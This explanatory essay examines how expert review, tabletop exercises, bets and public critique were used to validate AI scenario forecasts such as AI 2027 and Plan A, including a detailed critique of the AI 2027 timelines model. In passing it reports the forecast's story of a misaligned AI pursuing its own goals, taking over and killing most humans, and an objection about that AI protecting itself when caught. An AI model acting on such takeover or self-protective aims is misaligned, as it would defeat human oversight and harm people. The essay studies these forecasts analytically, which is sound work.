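# Using expert feedback to validate a scenario forecast: what consultation can and cannot establish

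## What is a scenario forecast, and what would validate it?

A scenario forecast is a dated, step-by-step story of the future that its authors offer as their best guess at what will happen. It combines features of two older practices. Forecasters usually put probabilities on separate questions with clear answers, such as who will win an election. Scenario planners, in oil companies and ministries, write several contrasting stories and ask how a plan would fare in each, without predicting which will happen. A scenario forecast has the narrative detail of the planners' stories and can turn out wrong like any other forecast. Scenario forecasts have become prominent in arguments about advanced AI, where authors often add that many experts commented on their drafts.

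Validating a claim means showing that it deserves belief, using some check other than the authors' own conviction. Whether consultation, which means asking outsiders to comment, can do this depends on the claim, and a long scenario contains very different kinds of claims.

### Forecasts, explorations and recommendations

The best-known scenario forecast is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small American nonprofit. *AI 2027* calls its story a "best guess", names predictive accuracy as the goal and says that it is not recommending anything. The story forks near the end, and the "best guess" label applies only to the part before the fork and to the "race" branch, which the team wrote as what seemed most plausible. The team wrote the "slowdown" branch by asking what would most likely leave humans in control.

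The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, published *The future of AI* in July 2025 to help policymakers test their plans against five scenarios, which range from a plateau in AI progress to a runaway take-off and have two endings each. CFG calls the scenarios "not predictive". The team defined nine yes-or-no conditions, such as whether AI agents can at least triple the speed of AI research, which give 512 possible combinations. It removed those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest. For example, CFG dropped the case in which powerful open models circulate without large-scale misuse "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to its readers. A scenario's inclusion therefore doesn't show that CFG thinks it probable. Yet one of the study's key takeaways is that non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely. That claim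 needs evidence from outside the scenarios, since the team chose them partly for their relevance to policy.

In July 2026 the team behind AI 2027 released *AI 2040: Plan A*. It describes the American and Chinese governments delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task, from 2030 to 2040. The team calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". According to a summary on the blog of the company Timewell, the team puts the chance of Plan A happening at 3 to 15 percent and the chance of an all-out race at 25 to 50 percent. A plan can be worth recommending even if it is unlikely to happen, so an expert reviewing Plan A has a different job from one reviewing a forecast, and has to judge whether the plan would work if governments tried it.

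So when an expert says "this could happen" about one of CFG's stories, that is nearly all the support the story needs. The same comment does little to support AI 2027, which presents its story as more likely than the alternatives.

### The story of AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the content of AI 2027 with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it for readability. AI 2027 follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses its AI systems to speed up AI research. China, some months behind, steals one of those systems in February 2027. A month later OpenBrain has a superhuman coder, an AI that does any coding job its best engineers can do, faster and more cheaply. By September its newest system outperforms every human researcher and has goals of its own. Staff find warning signs, a whistleblower tells the press,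 and a committee of officials and executives must decide whether to keep racing or slow down. In the ending where they keep racing, superintelligence arrives by the end of 2027 and the AIs kill nearly everyone in 2030. In the ending where they slow down, humans keep control, with a good deal of luck.

The year in the title was the authors' modal year, the single year they thought most likely for AI of this kind. It was not their median, the date by which they thought such AI had a 50% chance of arriving. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when drafting began in January 2024 and moved to 2028 two months before publication, by which time Lifland's was 2031. Lifland explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview of August 2026, that redating the story would have taken a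 great deal of work, and that the whole team still saw 2027 as one of the most likely years.

The mode and median of a forecast differ when it has a long tail. For example, a forecaster might give 10% to the years before 2027, 18% to 2027, 14% to 2028 and 10% to 2029, and spread the remaining 48% thinly over later years. Her mode is 2027 and her median falls in 2029, but she sees an 82% chance that 2027 is the wrong year. Several newspapers later compared the team's old mode with its new medians, and so overstated how far the team had pushed back its forecast. A reviewer can make the same mistake. Someone who says that 2027 "seems reasonable" may mean that it is the median, or only that it is possible.

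### Five kinds of claim

The few paragraphs about the theft of February 2027 contain every kind of claim that a scenario makes. In the story, China steals the weights of Agent-2, OpenBrain's newest model. Weights are the learned parameters that encode a model's core capabilities, according to a 2024 report on protecting them by RAND, an American research organisation. Whoever copies them can run the model. In the story, China's leaders, who are short of chips and about six months behind, order the theft. An insider helps, and OpenBrain detects it too late. Washington then sends military and intelligence staff to guard the company, and the race tightens.

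Part of this rests on facts about the present. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the research behind the passage, uses RAND's five security levels, which run from defence against hobbyists with $1,000 to defence against the most capable states spending up to $1 billion. Dean judged that in December 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic stood at level 2, good enough against opportunistic professionals but not against criminal syndicates or insiders. He made this judgement as an outsider, assuming that about a thousand employees could work with the weights. An audit, a hired team of intruders or a frank talk with the companies' security staff could check it. On a point like this, one reviewer with inside access can overturn the judgement, and consulting more reviewers without access adds almost nothing.

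Causal mechanisms need other evidence. Dean argues that companies gain more from letting many employees handle the weights than from locking them away, so insiders remain the weak point until the models become valuable enough to make locking them away worthwhile. In the story, China's leaders also use what may be their only chance at theft on this model, the stolen copy speeds up Chinese research, and Washington responds with tighter security and cyberattacks. Security engineers can test the claim about insiders against staged attacks and past cases of espionage, but they have no special insight into deliberations in Beijing. A China specialist might have that insight, but could not say how much a stolen model would help a laboratory that lacks chips. A mechanism can also fail at an early step, long before the dated event. In a mid-2026 timelines update, the AI Futures Project reported no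 sign of the national consolidation of Chinese AI that comes before the theft in the story.

A scenario forecast also includes numerical estimates and the models that produce them. Dean starts from the assumption that 0.5% of the American staff who know a leading company's most valuable research secrets are leaking them to the other side, a rate he takes roughly from the Manhattan Project, and he has it peak at 1% in 2026. With about 2,000 such people, 1% means 20 leaks. If that rate is ten times too high, there are still two leaks, enough for the secrets to get out. The company later cuts the group to 200, which at 0.5% leaves one expected spy. A tenfold error would now change the conclusion, because the expected number would fall to 0.1. Varying the inputs in this way shows which numbers are most worth an expert's time, but it cannot show that any of them is right.

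Where data are missing, authors can use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probabilities or estimates from experts rather than free comments. Dean drew on anonymous polls of security professionals at AI security workshops and found strong consensus that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. The polls support a less specific claim than the scenario, in which a particular state steals a particular model in a particular month.

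The value of such a poll depends partly on calibration, the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. If a well-calibrated expert calls many events 70% likely, about 70% of them happen. Checking an expert's calibration takes many questions with known answers. The poll's value also depends on independence, the degree to which the experts' errors are unrelated. Experts who go to the same workshops have heard the same talks, and if those talks exaggerated the skill of state hackers, the experts' answers will all be too high.

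None of this gives the probability of the whole path. Suppose the theft passage needs five things to go as written, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The passage then has a probability of 0.8⁵, about 33%, and the full story contains many such passages. Kokotajlo agrees, and in Jasmine Sun's interview *forecasts vs. fiction* (2025) he called the probability of "literally this scenario" "extremely small". He defends a family of futures that broadly resemble the story, but nobody can put a probability on that family without a rule for what belongs to it. The rule would have to settle, for example, whether a theft in late 2027 counts, or the theft of an older model. Without one, two experts with the same beliefs may disagree about whether the scenario is likely.

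Writing a scenario step by step can also distort it. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in the original edition of *AI 2027*, describe repeatedly asking themselves "what would happen next". Lifland pointed out on AXRP that this goes wrong if the answer is always the most likely step. If a drastic event has a 3% chance of occurring each month, the best guess for any given month is that it does not occur. But the chance that it occurs at least once over two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%, so a scenario made of the most likely months would leave out an event that is more likely than not. Lifland thought in hindsight that the team had probably included too few surprises.

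A scenario forecast also implies that nothing important is missing, though authors rarely write this down. In AI 2027, China closes the gap by theft, but CFG's stories contain other routes. In one, rival firms hire away the leading company's researchers and learn its secrets from them; in another, a Chinese company has comparable systems of its own and releases some of them openly. If either route is open, the security of OpenBrain's servers matters less to the race than a reader of AI 2027 would suppose. Rival scenarios and reviewers from unfamiliar fields can reveal missing possibilities, but no test can show that none remain. CFG asked its expert group for plausible stories it had missed. However, Kokotajlo and Lifland advised CFG, and Daan Juijn, one of CFG's authors, reviewed AI 2027, so if both teams overlooked a possibility, they may have done so for the same reason.

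### Why some events are hard to test

A weather forecaster learns by the next day whether it rained, and makes hundreds of forecasts a year. Forecasts of some other events are hard to test because nobody can score them soon enough, or often enough, to learn from the results.

The later chapters of a scenario are less certain than the early ones, most obviously because they are further away in time. AI 2027 says that its forecast through 2026 relies heavily on extending straight trend lines, and that the changes it describes for 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page names April 2027 as the last point in the story that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". If the early chapters prove accurate, that is therefore good evidence about the trend lines, but much weaker evidence about what governments would do once a superhuman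 coder exists.

Some events also happen only once. Suppose one expert gave the theft an 80% chance and another gave it 40%. If it happens, the result favours the first expert two to one (0.8 against 0.4). If it does not, the result favours the second three to one (0.6 against 0.2). Either result is useful evidence, but neither would settle which expert understands the subject better.

People's choices also make a scenario forecast harder to score. Since mid-2026 the AI Futures Project has stated its timelines on the condition that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so if governments slow it down, those forecasts can't be scored. The forecast may also influence these choices. A company that reads AI 2027 and secures its model weights could prevent the theft the scenario predicts, and an accurate warning would then look like a mistake. A forecast could also help bring about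 what it predicts. Sun suggested to Kokotajlo that engineers sometimes build what they have read about, and that AI systems might learn from takeover stories to act them out. Kokotajlo answered that a company whose AI would take over because of such reading is building it the wrong way. He may be right, but his answer doesn't help anyone tell later whether the forecast was accurate or merely influential.

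Some outcomes may also be hard to check. Thieves and victims both have reasons to hide a theft of model weights, so an absence of news would prove little. The race ending is the extreme case, because nobody would survive to confirm it. The people who called extinction unlikely will appear to have been right in every future where someone is left to check.

### Reviewing a text and endorsing it

For events like these, expert opinion is often the closest thing to a check that authors can get in time to be useful, so it matters what the experts actually said. More than 100 people gave feedback on AI 2027, and the published list of reviewers includes Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims that human-level AI is near. He is listed because he reviewed the text, which doesn't mean he came to agree with it. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, went further and recommended the scenario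 in a blurb, but he praised it for helping people notice important questions and added that "Nobody has a crystal ball". CFG thanks its advisers in its acknowledgements and says that their help "does not imply their endorsement".

Experts who endorse a scenario are endorsing particular claims in it. A security engineer who finds no fault with the passage on the theft has vouched, at most, for the security levels and the feasibility of the break-in. She may believe that Beijing would never order it, or have no view, and nobody may have asked her. If the acknowledgements say only that she reviewed the scenario, readers can't tell whether her approval extends to Beijing's order or to the end of the world. They would need to know which passages she read closely and what she wrote about them.

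## How do scenario authors collect and use expert feedback?

Scenario authors mostly collect feedback by circulating drafts, interviewing specialists, and running workshops and role-playing exercises. Some also invite criticism after publication. Experts interviewed before the writing starts can shape the whole story, while those who comment on a nearly finished draft may change only the details.

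### Drafting AI 2027

Eli Lifland wrote the first draft of what became AI 2027 in early 2024, with some help from Daniel Kokotajlo, as he recalled on AXRP. Thomas Larsen joined about six months later, and the work took another nine months. According to the AI Futures Project, the authors wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and did it again. They added the more hopeful ending afterwards and wrote several versions of it.

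Lisa Thiergart and David Abecassis contributed ideas and feedback early on, and many more people commented on later drafts. Abecassis also wrote a different branch of the story, which the team links to from its website but did not include in the scenario.

The effect a comment could have depended on when it arrived. The team did most of its work on computing power early, and Lifland said it could adjust those numbers late without disturbing much else. It forecast timelines and takeoff (the speed of progress from automated coding to superintelligence) later, when changing the story's dates was already a large job. The takeoff forecast affected the spacing between milestones, but Lifland described both forecast documents as mainly explaining the team's reasoning. A reviewer who convinced the team in early 2025 that superhuman AI would come later than 2027 could have changed its stated forecast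 without changing the story, just as the story kept its dates when Kokotajlo's own median moved later.

The AI Futures Project has given different figures for the number of reviewers. On the front page of AI 2027, the team mentions feedback from over 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in technical work. On the About page, it writes that "hundreds of people" reviewed the text. The team may have counted reviews differently, for example by including people who made a single remark in the larger figure. About 80 people agreed to have their names published. They were not all outsiders to the project, since one of them, Nikola Jurkovic, co-wrote the timelines forecast. Neither figure shows how many people examined a particular part, such as the security forecast.

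The team also obtained independent forecasts from FutureSearch, a forecasting company, for its research on timelines, takeoff and company revenue. A forecaster has to give a number, which shows how large any disagreement is. A reviewer who writes that a date "seems early" could mean by six months or by thirty years.

### Tabletop exercises

Kokotajlo's team also learned from tabletop exercises, in which participants play the roles of companies, governments or AI systems as a scenario unfolds. The team's exercise takes four hours and works for 8 to 14 people. It begins in April 2027 in the scenario, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen the system's weights. Past players include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as congressional staff and journalists.

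The AI Futures Project reports that most games end with superintelligence. Every game has cyberattacks, some have an invasion of Taiwan, and a few have turned into a third world war. In some games the governments do little and the leading company ends up with the power.

An exercise can expose problems that a reader of a draft would miss. Suppose a draft says that the American president lets the leading company carry on. A reader may accept this, but someone playing the president has to decide whether to allow it while the person playing China's leader is already responding. The authors say their research and these exercises forced them to be much more concrete than people usually are when discussing the subject, and gave them a better sense of the strategic choices.

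The exercises provide no such test of what comes before April 2027. Players accept the superhuman coder and the stolen weights as given, so playing more games could not show whether to expect either by that date. How often an outcome occurs across games is also weak evidence of how likely it is, because the frequency depends on the starting position and on how fast the organisers let AI research advance. And because players risk nothing, they may start a war that a real leader would avoid.

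The team's counts of its exercises also vary. It reports about 25 on the front page, and both "more than a dozen" and "over 30" on the About page, perhaps because it wrote the passages at different times and kept running the exercise. With 8 to 14 players each, 25 exercises would have had 200 to 350 places. Adding these players to the number of reviewers would be a mistake, because people can play without having read the draft.

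*Intelligence Rising*, a predecessor of the AI 2027 exercise, dates from 2018. Its players act for states and AI companies racing to develop transformative AI. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues drew lessons from the experiences of its facilitators. Facilitators who have watched many groups can notice patterns that a player in one game can't, but they are still observing behaviour under rules that they or their colleagues wrote.

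### Structured feedback at the Centre for Future Generations

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) followed a more formal procedure for its five scenarios. It began inviting experts in July and August 2024, shared its first draft in September and held structured feedback sessions in November. Experts who could not attend sent written comments or joined calls between January and April 2025. CFG also swapped criticism informally with other scenario authors, including the AI 2027 team.

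CFG chose people from academia, civil society and government, and excluded anyone with a direct industry affiliation to keep commercial interests out. It wanted expertise in AI forecasting, Chinese AI governance, American national security and biological risks. It describes a group of 20, but its published list has 18 names, including three of CFG's own senior fellows.

CFG excluded employees of AI companies to reduce bias, because they have commercial interests. This also meant losing some of what they know and outsiders have to guess, such as how many of their colleagues can access a model's weights. The AI 2027 team, by contrast, invited staff from the leading companies to its exercises.

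CFG asked its experts whether the scenarios were plausible, what the analysis had missed and whether it represented the key actors properly. It also asked specialists separate questions. For example, it asked biosecurity experts about the development of biological weapons with the help of advanced AI models, and regional specialists about AI progress in China. Targeted questions make the answers easier to interpret. A biosecurity expert who doesn't comment on the weapons passage in a long draft may have skipped it, but if CFG asks her about that passage and she raises no objection, that is some evidence that she finds it plausible.

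The experts could write comments on the drafts or take part in online discussions. CFG based this arrangement partly on the Delphi method, which consults a panel in rounds. In the discussions, a China specialist could correct a forecaster immediately, but participants could also influence one another before each had given a separate opinion.

CFG then gathered the comments from its notes, grouped similar ones, checked them for consistency and drew up a list of changes. Some changes added material, such as a fuller account of how the spread of AI might affect major economies. Another dropped the draft arms-race scenario's assumption that escalating competition, especially between state-backed projects, would lead to acute conflict. The feedback raised the possibility that countries would instead act more cautiously and avoid a direct clash, and that the world would stay divided between several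 powers for a long time. CFG thought both outcomes mattered for policy, so it wrote them as two endings.

The experts showed that rivalry need not end in war. CFG could accept the point without deciding which ending was more likely, because it had chosen not to assign likelihoods to its scenarios. Scenario forecasters who offer one path as their best guess can't settle a disagreement so easily. They have to reject the reviewer's alternative, rewrite the path or, as with Abecassis's branch, publish the alternative separately.

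CFG's account describes the suggestions it adopted but not those it rejected, so readers can't tell what happened to objections that only one person raised. Grouping similar comments shows which concerns many reviewers share, but a specialist's most valuable comment may be one that no other reviewer knows enough to make.

CFG admits that its group may have underrepresented some perspectives. The process took a lot of time, some key experts could not join at first because of their schedules, and a few who had agreed to help did not take part fully. CFG also added late developments, including the release of a competitive model by the Chinese company DeepSeek, without structured feedback from outside. Those developments led it to write an updated ending for its take-off scenario. The group's sessions in November 2024 therefore covered an earlier version of the text that lacked some of what CFG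 published.

### Experts as sources and as voters

Some projects consult experts before drafting begins. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports work on emerging technologies, published two scenarios under the title *AI Pathways*. In one, people get many of the benefits of advanced AI from powerful tools that have little ability to act on their own. The other follows "d/acc", short for decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration, in which progress comes from many independent groups and favours protective technologies. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers interviewed experts before writing both scenarios, then put the written reports through several rounds of feedback.

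Each pathway has 13 named contributors. The tool pathway's contributors include people from Anthropic, Google and DeepMind, whom CFG's rule would have excluded. The d/acc pathway's contributors include Vitalik Buterin of Ethereum and two members of the institute itself. The institute says that being listed does not imply endorsement of the result.

Interviews bring in knowledge that the authors lack, but they make later feedback harder to interpret. Suppose an engineer tells the authors that a defensive technology could be ready by 2030. They put this in the scenario, and she approves the draft. Her approval shows that they understood her correctly. To find out whether 2030 is realistic, they would need to ask someone else.

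The institute did open the scenarios to people outside the two lists. It launched questions about key milestones in each pathway with Metaculus, a public forecasting website, and offered $5,000 in prizes to the eight people who wrote the best comments. It also recorded a podcast in which Anthony Aguirre, a contributor to the tool pathway, stress-tested that scenario.

Experts helped the British Government Office for Science select its scenarios. The office's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates a set that it developed in 2023 with the help of more than 70 experts. For the 2023 set, the office identified five major uncertainties, such as how capable AI would become, and defined two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. It removed the implausible and incoherent ones, and the experts voted for the five of the remaining 13 that they judged most diverse and informative.

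A policymaker cannot learn from this vote which futures are likely, because voters who want a diverse set have reason to pass over a probable scenario that closely resembles one already chosen and prefer an improbable one that adds something new. This is a sensible way to choose for a government that wants to test its plans under varied conditions. The office left estimates of likelihood out of the project.

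For the 2026 update, the office rewrote its evidence and scenarios with the help of workshops and peer review, drawing on people from government, academia and industry. The 2023 framework had treated job losses as part of the wider question of how far people adopt AI. In response to the peer reviewers' comments, the office made labour displacement a separate, sixth uncertainty. This makes it easier to distinguish two of the new scenarios, "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy". AI reaches a similar level of capability and comes into wide use in both, but in the first, humans stay involved in most tasks and many new jobs appear, while in the second, a large proportion of office workers lose their jobs.

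Reviewers are well placed to make this kind of correction. The Government Office for Science could check by reasoning alone, without waiting until 2030, that wide use of AI and mass unemployment are different things. It could not use reasoning alone to check a reviewer's opinion on how many jobs will disappear.

### Paying for criticism after publication

When the AI Futures Project released AI 2027, it invited readers to challenge it and offered them money:

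- $100 for finding an error
- at least $250 for changing the authors' minds on an important forecast, enough that they would have written a substantially different scenario
- $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario

It also offered to bet against people who disagreed with its forecasts. Under these terms, an unknown reader with a good argument can earn as much as a famous professor. However, the authors decide whether a reported error is real and whether a critic has changed their minds. A critic who is right gets nothing if the authors are too confident to see their mistake.

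Bets deal with part of this problem, because the two sides can appoint an outside judge and wait for the result. The AI Futures Project confirmed two bets in the first weeks. Diego Basch bet $100 at even odds that AI would not reach the superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028. Jan Kulveit bet that AI 2027 would turn out less accurate than *What 2026 Looks Like*, Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario. Kulveit pays $800 if he loses and receives $100 if he wins, so the bet makes financial sense for him only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 8 in 9.

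Many other people offered bets, but the team noticed that most depended on whether AI progress would accelerate explosively in 2027 or 2028. Since those bets would all test the same claim, the team asked for conditional bets on what would happen if the acceleration came, which could test other parts of the story.

The team also called for alternative scenarios, but Lifland said on AXRP in 2026 that the submissions were less exciting than the team had hoped. In an early one, by a writer called Yitzi, a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests delay the acceleration into the next decade. The team agreed that this could happen, but replied that each shock was unlikely by itself, even if at least one of them was likely. Some of the most useful criticism of the timelines model came from readers after publication.

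Publication also revealed disagreements that the list of reviewers in the acknowledgements had not shown. Steve Newman, a listed reviewer, wrote an article calling AI 2027 a bet against Amdahl's law. This rule from computing says how much a whole job can speed up when only part of it gets faster. If 5% of the work can't go any faster, the whole job can never go more than 20 times faster. AI 2027 predicted that AI would compress about a century of research into roughly a year, and Newman predicted that at least one bottleneck would prevent this. The AI 2027 team endorsed a reply by Ryan Greenblatt, another listed reviewer. Greenblatt argued that no task would have to wait for slow humans once AI systems were better than the best researchers, but he accepted that a shortage of computing power could be very important.

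Authors may also have considered and rejected an objection before anyone raises it in public. The researcher Wei Dai asked why Agent-4, the misaligned AI in the story, does nothing to protect itself when its developers catch it. Kokotajlo replied that this was a good objection and that he had thought of it earlier, but had left the story unchanged because he could see several explanations for the AI's behaviour. His explanations may be adequate, but readers could not assess them until Wei Dai asked.

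### Who reviewed Plan A?

The same team's next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, recommends that the United States and China jointly slow the development of superintelligence. The *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum lists Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Lifland, Greenblatt and Kokotajlo as authors. Greenblatt had reviewed the team's earlier work before becoming a co-author.

At least two people outside this group commented before publication. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes one early reviewer, the writer Andy Masley. Masley listed the plan's main assumptions, including that AI progress will be extremely rapid and that AI can readily replace human work. He said he had no idea whether they were true, but was surprised by how hard it was to find holes in the conclusions if he granted them. His review supports only the reasoning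 from the assumptions to the conclusions.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, criticised the plan while the team was writing it and then published an essay about his remaining objections. He found it hard to tell which events the authors were recommending and which they had included for realism. He also wanted a slower transfer of power to AI systems, and suggested removing the dates so that readers would focus on the details rather than the year 2040. Larsen responded by pointing to a supplement that separates the hopeful parts from the realistic ones. Because Ngo published his criticism, readers can see which objections he still had after the drafting, which they can't do for most AI 2027 reviewers.

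Other contributors had reservations too. A staff member at Lightcone Infrastructure, which built the AI 2027 website, wrote in the public discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement that they had worked on Plan A for many months. They thought it was a tremendous contribution and the best plan anyone had written up in such detail, but not the best plan they had seen.

The authors did not fully agree among themselves either. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text but is not a named author, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the two governments would try to locate every advanced AI chip. The team estimates that they could find 98.5%, and that a country secretly using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to set off an explosion in AI capabilities. This is one reason the plan limits the slowdown to a decade or two. Yet according to *Additional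 research for Plan A*, many team members had different intuitions about such covert projects and remain quite uncertain. If the hidden share were much larger, the agreement might be safe for a much shorter time.

Some edits had more to do with the audience than with accuracy. Alexander had used the name "Golden Path" for the plan's middle course between too fast and too slow, and colleagues removed the phrase as undignified. The team also moved a discussion of how to divide up galaxies out of the main text because they feared policymakers in Washington would find it strange. Such changes may make readers more willing to consider a plan, but they don't make the plan more likely to work. When authors say they revised a draft many times, some of the revisions may be of this kind.

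The review continued after release. In one AI Futures Project discussion, an author agreed with a commenter that it may be very difficult to make AI systems good enough at philosophy to take over the hardest decisions. The author wished the team had thought about this more carefully. Lawfare's *Latest in Podcasts and Multimedia* reports that Kokotajlo has already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan.

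### The procedures compared

| Project | Who chose the reviewers | What the organisers asked for | Could reviewers see each other's comments? | Comments or dissent in public | Known changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | The authors; anyone could respond after release | Comments on drafts, decisions in exercises, separate forecasts | Unclear for drafts; exercise participants played together | One reviewer's alternative branch; further dissent after release | Exercises made the story more concrete |
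| CFG's five scenarios | CFG | Views on plausibility, gaps and key actors; answers to specialist questions | Yes, in online discussions | A summary of the main changes | A second arms-race ending; more on major economies |
| *AI Pathways* | The Foresight Institute | Interviews, then comments on the written reports | Unclear | Metaculus comments; a podcast with one contributor | Interviews shaped the content from the start |
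| *AI Scenarios 2030* | The Government Office for Science | Workshop contributions and a vote in 2023; workshops and peer review for the update | Yes, in workshops; unclear for peer review | A summary of changes to the framework | Labour displacement became a separate uncertainty |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | The authors; anyone could respond after release | Criticism of drafts | Unclear before release; yes in public threads | Ngo's essay; public threads with authors' replies | Kokotajlo revised his estimate of the plan's chances after release |

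## What did the reviewers of AI 2027 miss, and why?

More than 100 people gave feedback on AI 2027 before it came out. In June 2025, two months after publication, a computational physicist who writes as titotal posted a long critique of its timelines forecast, the document that explains why the authors thought a superhuman coder could arrive by 2027. He had gone through the text and the roughly 300 lines of code in his spare time and found flaws that no reviewer had raised. The authors replied in detail and explained who had read what, so outsiders can trace how so many people missed the flaws.

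### How the timelines model worked

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines a superhuman coder as a system that finishes coding tasks 30 times faster than a company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many copies at that speed as it has human research engineers, using 5% of its computing power.

The AI 2027 forecasters built two models of when a superhuman coder would arrive. The simpler one, which they call time horizon extension, starts from measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR gives the same software tasks to people and to AI systems and records how long the people take. An AI system's 80% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model in early 2025, this was 15 minutes. The forecasters extended the trend until the horizon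 was long enough for a superhuman coder. Lifland thought the horizon would need to reach 10 years of work, while Jurkovic thought 1.5 months would be enough.

Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that the time horizon was doubling every 4.5 months. METR's data showed it doubling about every 7 months between 2019 and 2025, and about every 3.5 months since 2024, though the recent figure came from few data points. Lifland gave a 45% chance to exponential growth, in which the doubling time stays constant, and 45% to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Jurkovic gave them 50% and 40%. Both gave the remaining 10% to slowing growth. Their main conceptual argument for superexponential growth was that moving from one-month to two-month tasks may require fewer new skills than moving from one-day to two-day tasks.

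The authors trusted their second model, "benchmarks and gaps", more. It first estimates when AI will match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of engineering tasks from AI research. It then adds time for the remaining gaps, such as working in very large codebases or without automatic feedback. Both models also assume that AI will increasingly speed up AI research, which brings every date forward.

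### A curve that reaches infinity in 45 months

On the superexponential curve, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third about 3.65. The time needed for n doublings is therefore

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 4.5/0.1 = 45 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into that time, so the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028, 45 months after March 2025. The formula breaks down after that date, and when titotal used it to calculate the time horizon in 2030, the result was a complex number.

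The 45 months depend only on the first doubling time and the 10% reduction, not on the starting horizon or the horizon that a superhuman coder needs. The table shows how long AI would take to reach Lifland's threshold of 10 working years from two starting points, leaving aside the effect of AI on research and the adjustments for cost and speed.

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
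|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16.3 | 73 months | 36.9 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 52.1 | 234 months | 44.8 months |

Starting 60 billion times lower adds more than 13 years on the exponential curve, but only about eight months on the superexponential one.

A Reddit user had tried this on the full simulation, replacing 15 minutes with 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date for the superhuman coder was still mid-2026, but the median moved from 2027 to 2035 because more than half of the simulated runs use one of the other curves.

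Nobody thinks that AI systems have a time horizon of nanoseconds, and titotal accepted that a curve can be a useful approximation over a short period even if it fails later. Lifland clarified in the forecast that anyone who greatly lowers the starting horizon should also lower the probability of superexponential growth, because the arguments for it are stronger at long horizons. This is a fair answer to the nanosecond test taken literally, but the test also shows that the measured ability of present AI systems hardly affects the date on this curve. The date depends almost entirely on the first doubling time and on the 10% by which each later doubling time shrinks. The forecast gave the first doubling time a range of 2.5 to 9 months, but it gave the 10% no range and did not explain the choice, although 5% would have put the infinite horizon at 90 months and 15% at 30.

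### What else titotal found

The simulation had no truly exponential case. It applied the research speed-up to every run, so even the curve labelled exponential grew faster than exponentially.

titotal then ran the formula for this speed-up backwards in time. It implied that AI progress in 2025 was already 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate, in the same document, was that AI tools had made algorithmic progress 3 to 30% faster. The authors replied that they had not been able to dig deeply into this part of the critique. In December 2025 they disclosed a bug in the formula. If AI multiplied the speed of progress by 1.1 at the start and by 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrived, the multiplier halfway should have been 1.87, but the code gave 3.06. According to Lifland and Jurkovic, this changed the model's median by about nine months. The formula they had intended never falls below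 1, even when someone runs it backwards, so it could not have produced the 66%. titotal had found a symptom of the bug six months before the authors announced it.

He also discovered that a curve in the write-up had no direct effect on the results. It was fitted to past RE-Bench scores and reached the level of the best humans in 2026. The simulation instead used date ranges the forecasters had chosen themselves. titotal at first called this a falsehood, then apologised when he found the ranges in a table, though he still considered the write-up misleading. Lifland said the curve had informed the ranges and agreed that the text should have made the relationship clear.

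A graph on the AI 2027 website had simpler mistakes. It showed the time horizon bending steeply upwards, and Scott Alexander and Kokotajlo posted versions of it as new AI models came out. Lifland confirmed that the curve did not come from the timelines model. The caption said that each doubling got 15% easier, but the model used 10%. The graph put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of the correct 15, and it left out the two oldest data points, GPT-2 and GPT-3, which would have made the fit look worse.

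One of the arguments for superexponential growth supports the opposite conclusion. AI 2027 noted that companies now release models sooner after training them, and took this as a sign that progress was accelerating more than the data showed. But if companies held older models longer before releasing them, the real intervals between models were longer than the release dates suggest, so recent progress looks faster than it was.

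The most general objection was that METR's series had only 11 data points. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to them, each with three adjustable parameters, and both matched the data closely. By 2030, one curve reached an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of only a few months. Since the data gave no basis for choosing between them, the forecast depended on the authors' reasons for preferring one shape, which titotal found weak.

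titotal describes himself as no expert on AI. Some of these problems needed experience with computational models, and others only needed someone to compare the graph with METR's figures.

### Who had read the model?

Lifland later said that the team sent the timelines write-up to everyone who received the later drafts of the scenario, but he thinks almost none of them looked at it. The team also asked a few people to review the timelines forecasts specifically, most notably forecasters at FutureSearch, which it then added as an author. It mainly wanted them to estimate the model's inputs and did not specifically ask about its structure, though they formed some opinions about it and much preferred benchmarks and gaps to time horizon extension. According to Lifland, no one raised the criticisms that titotal made.

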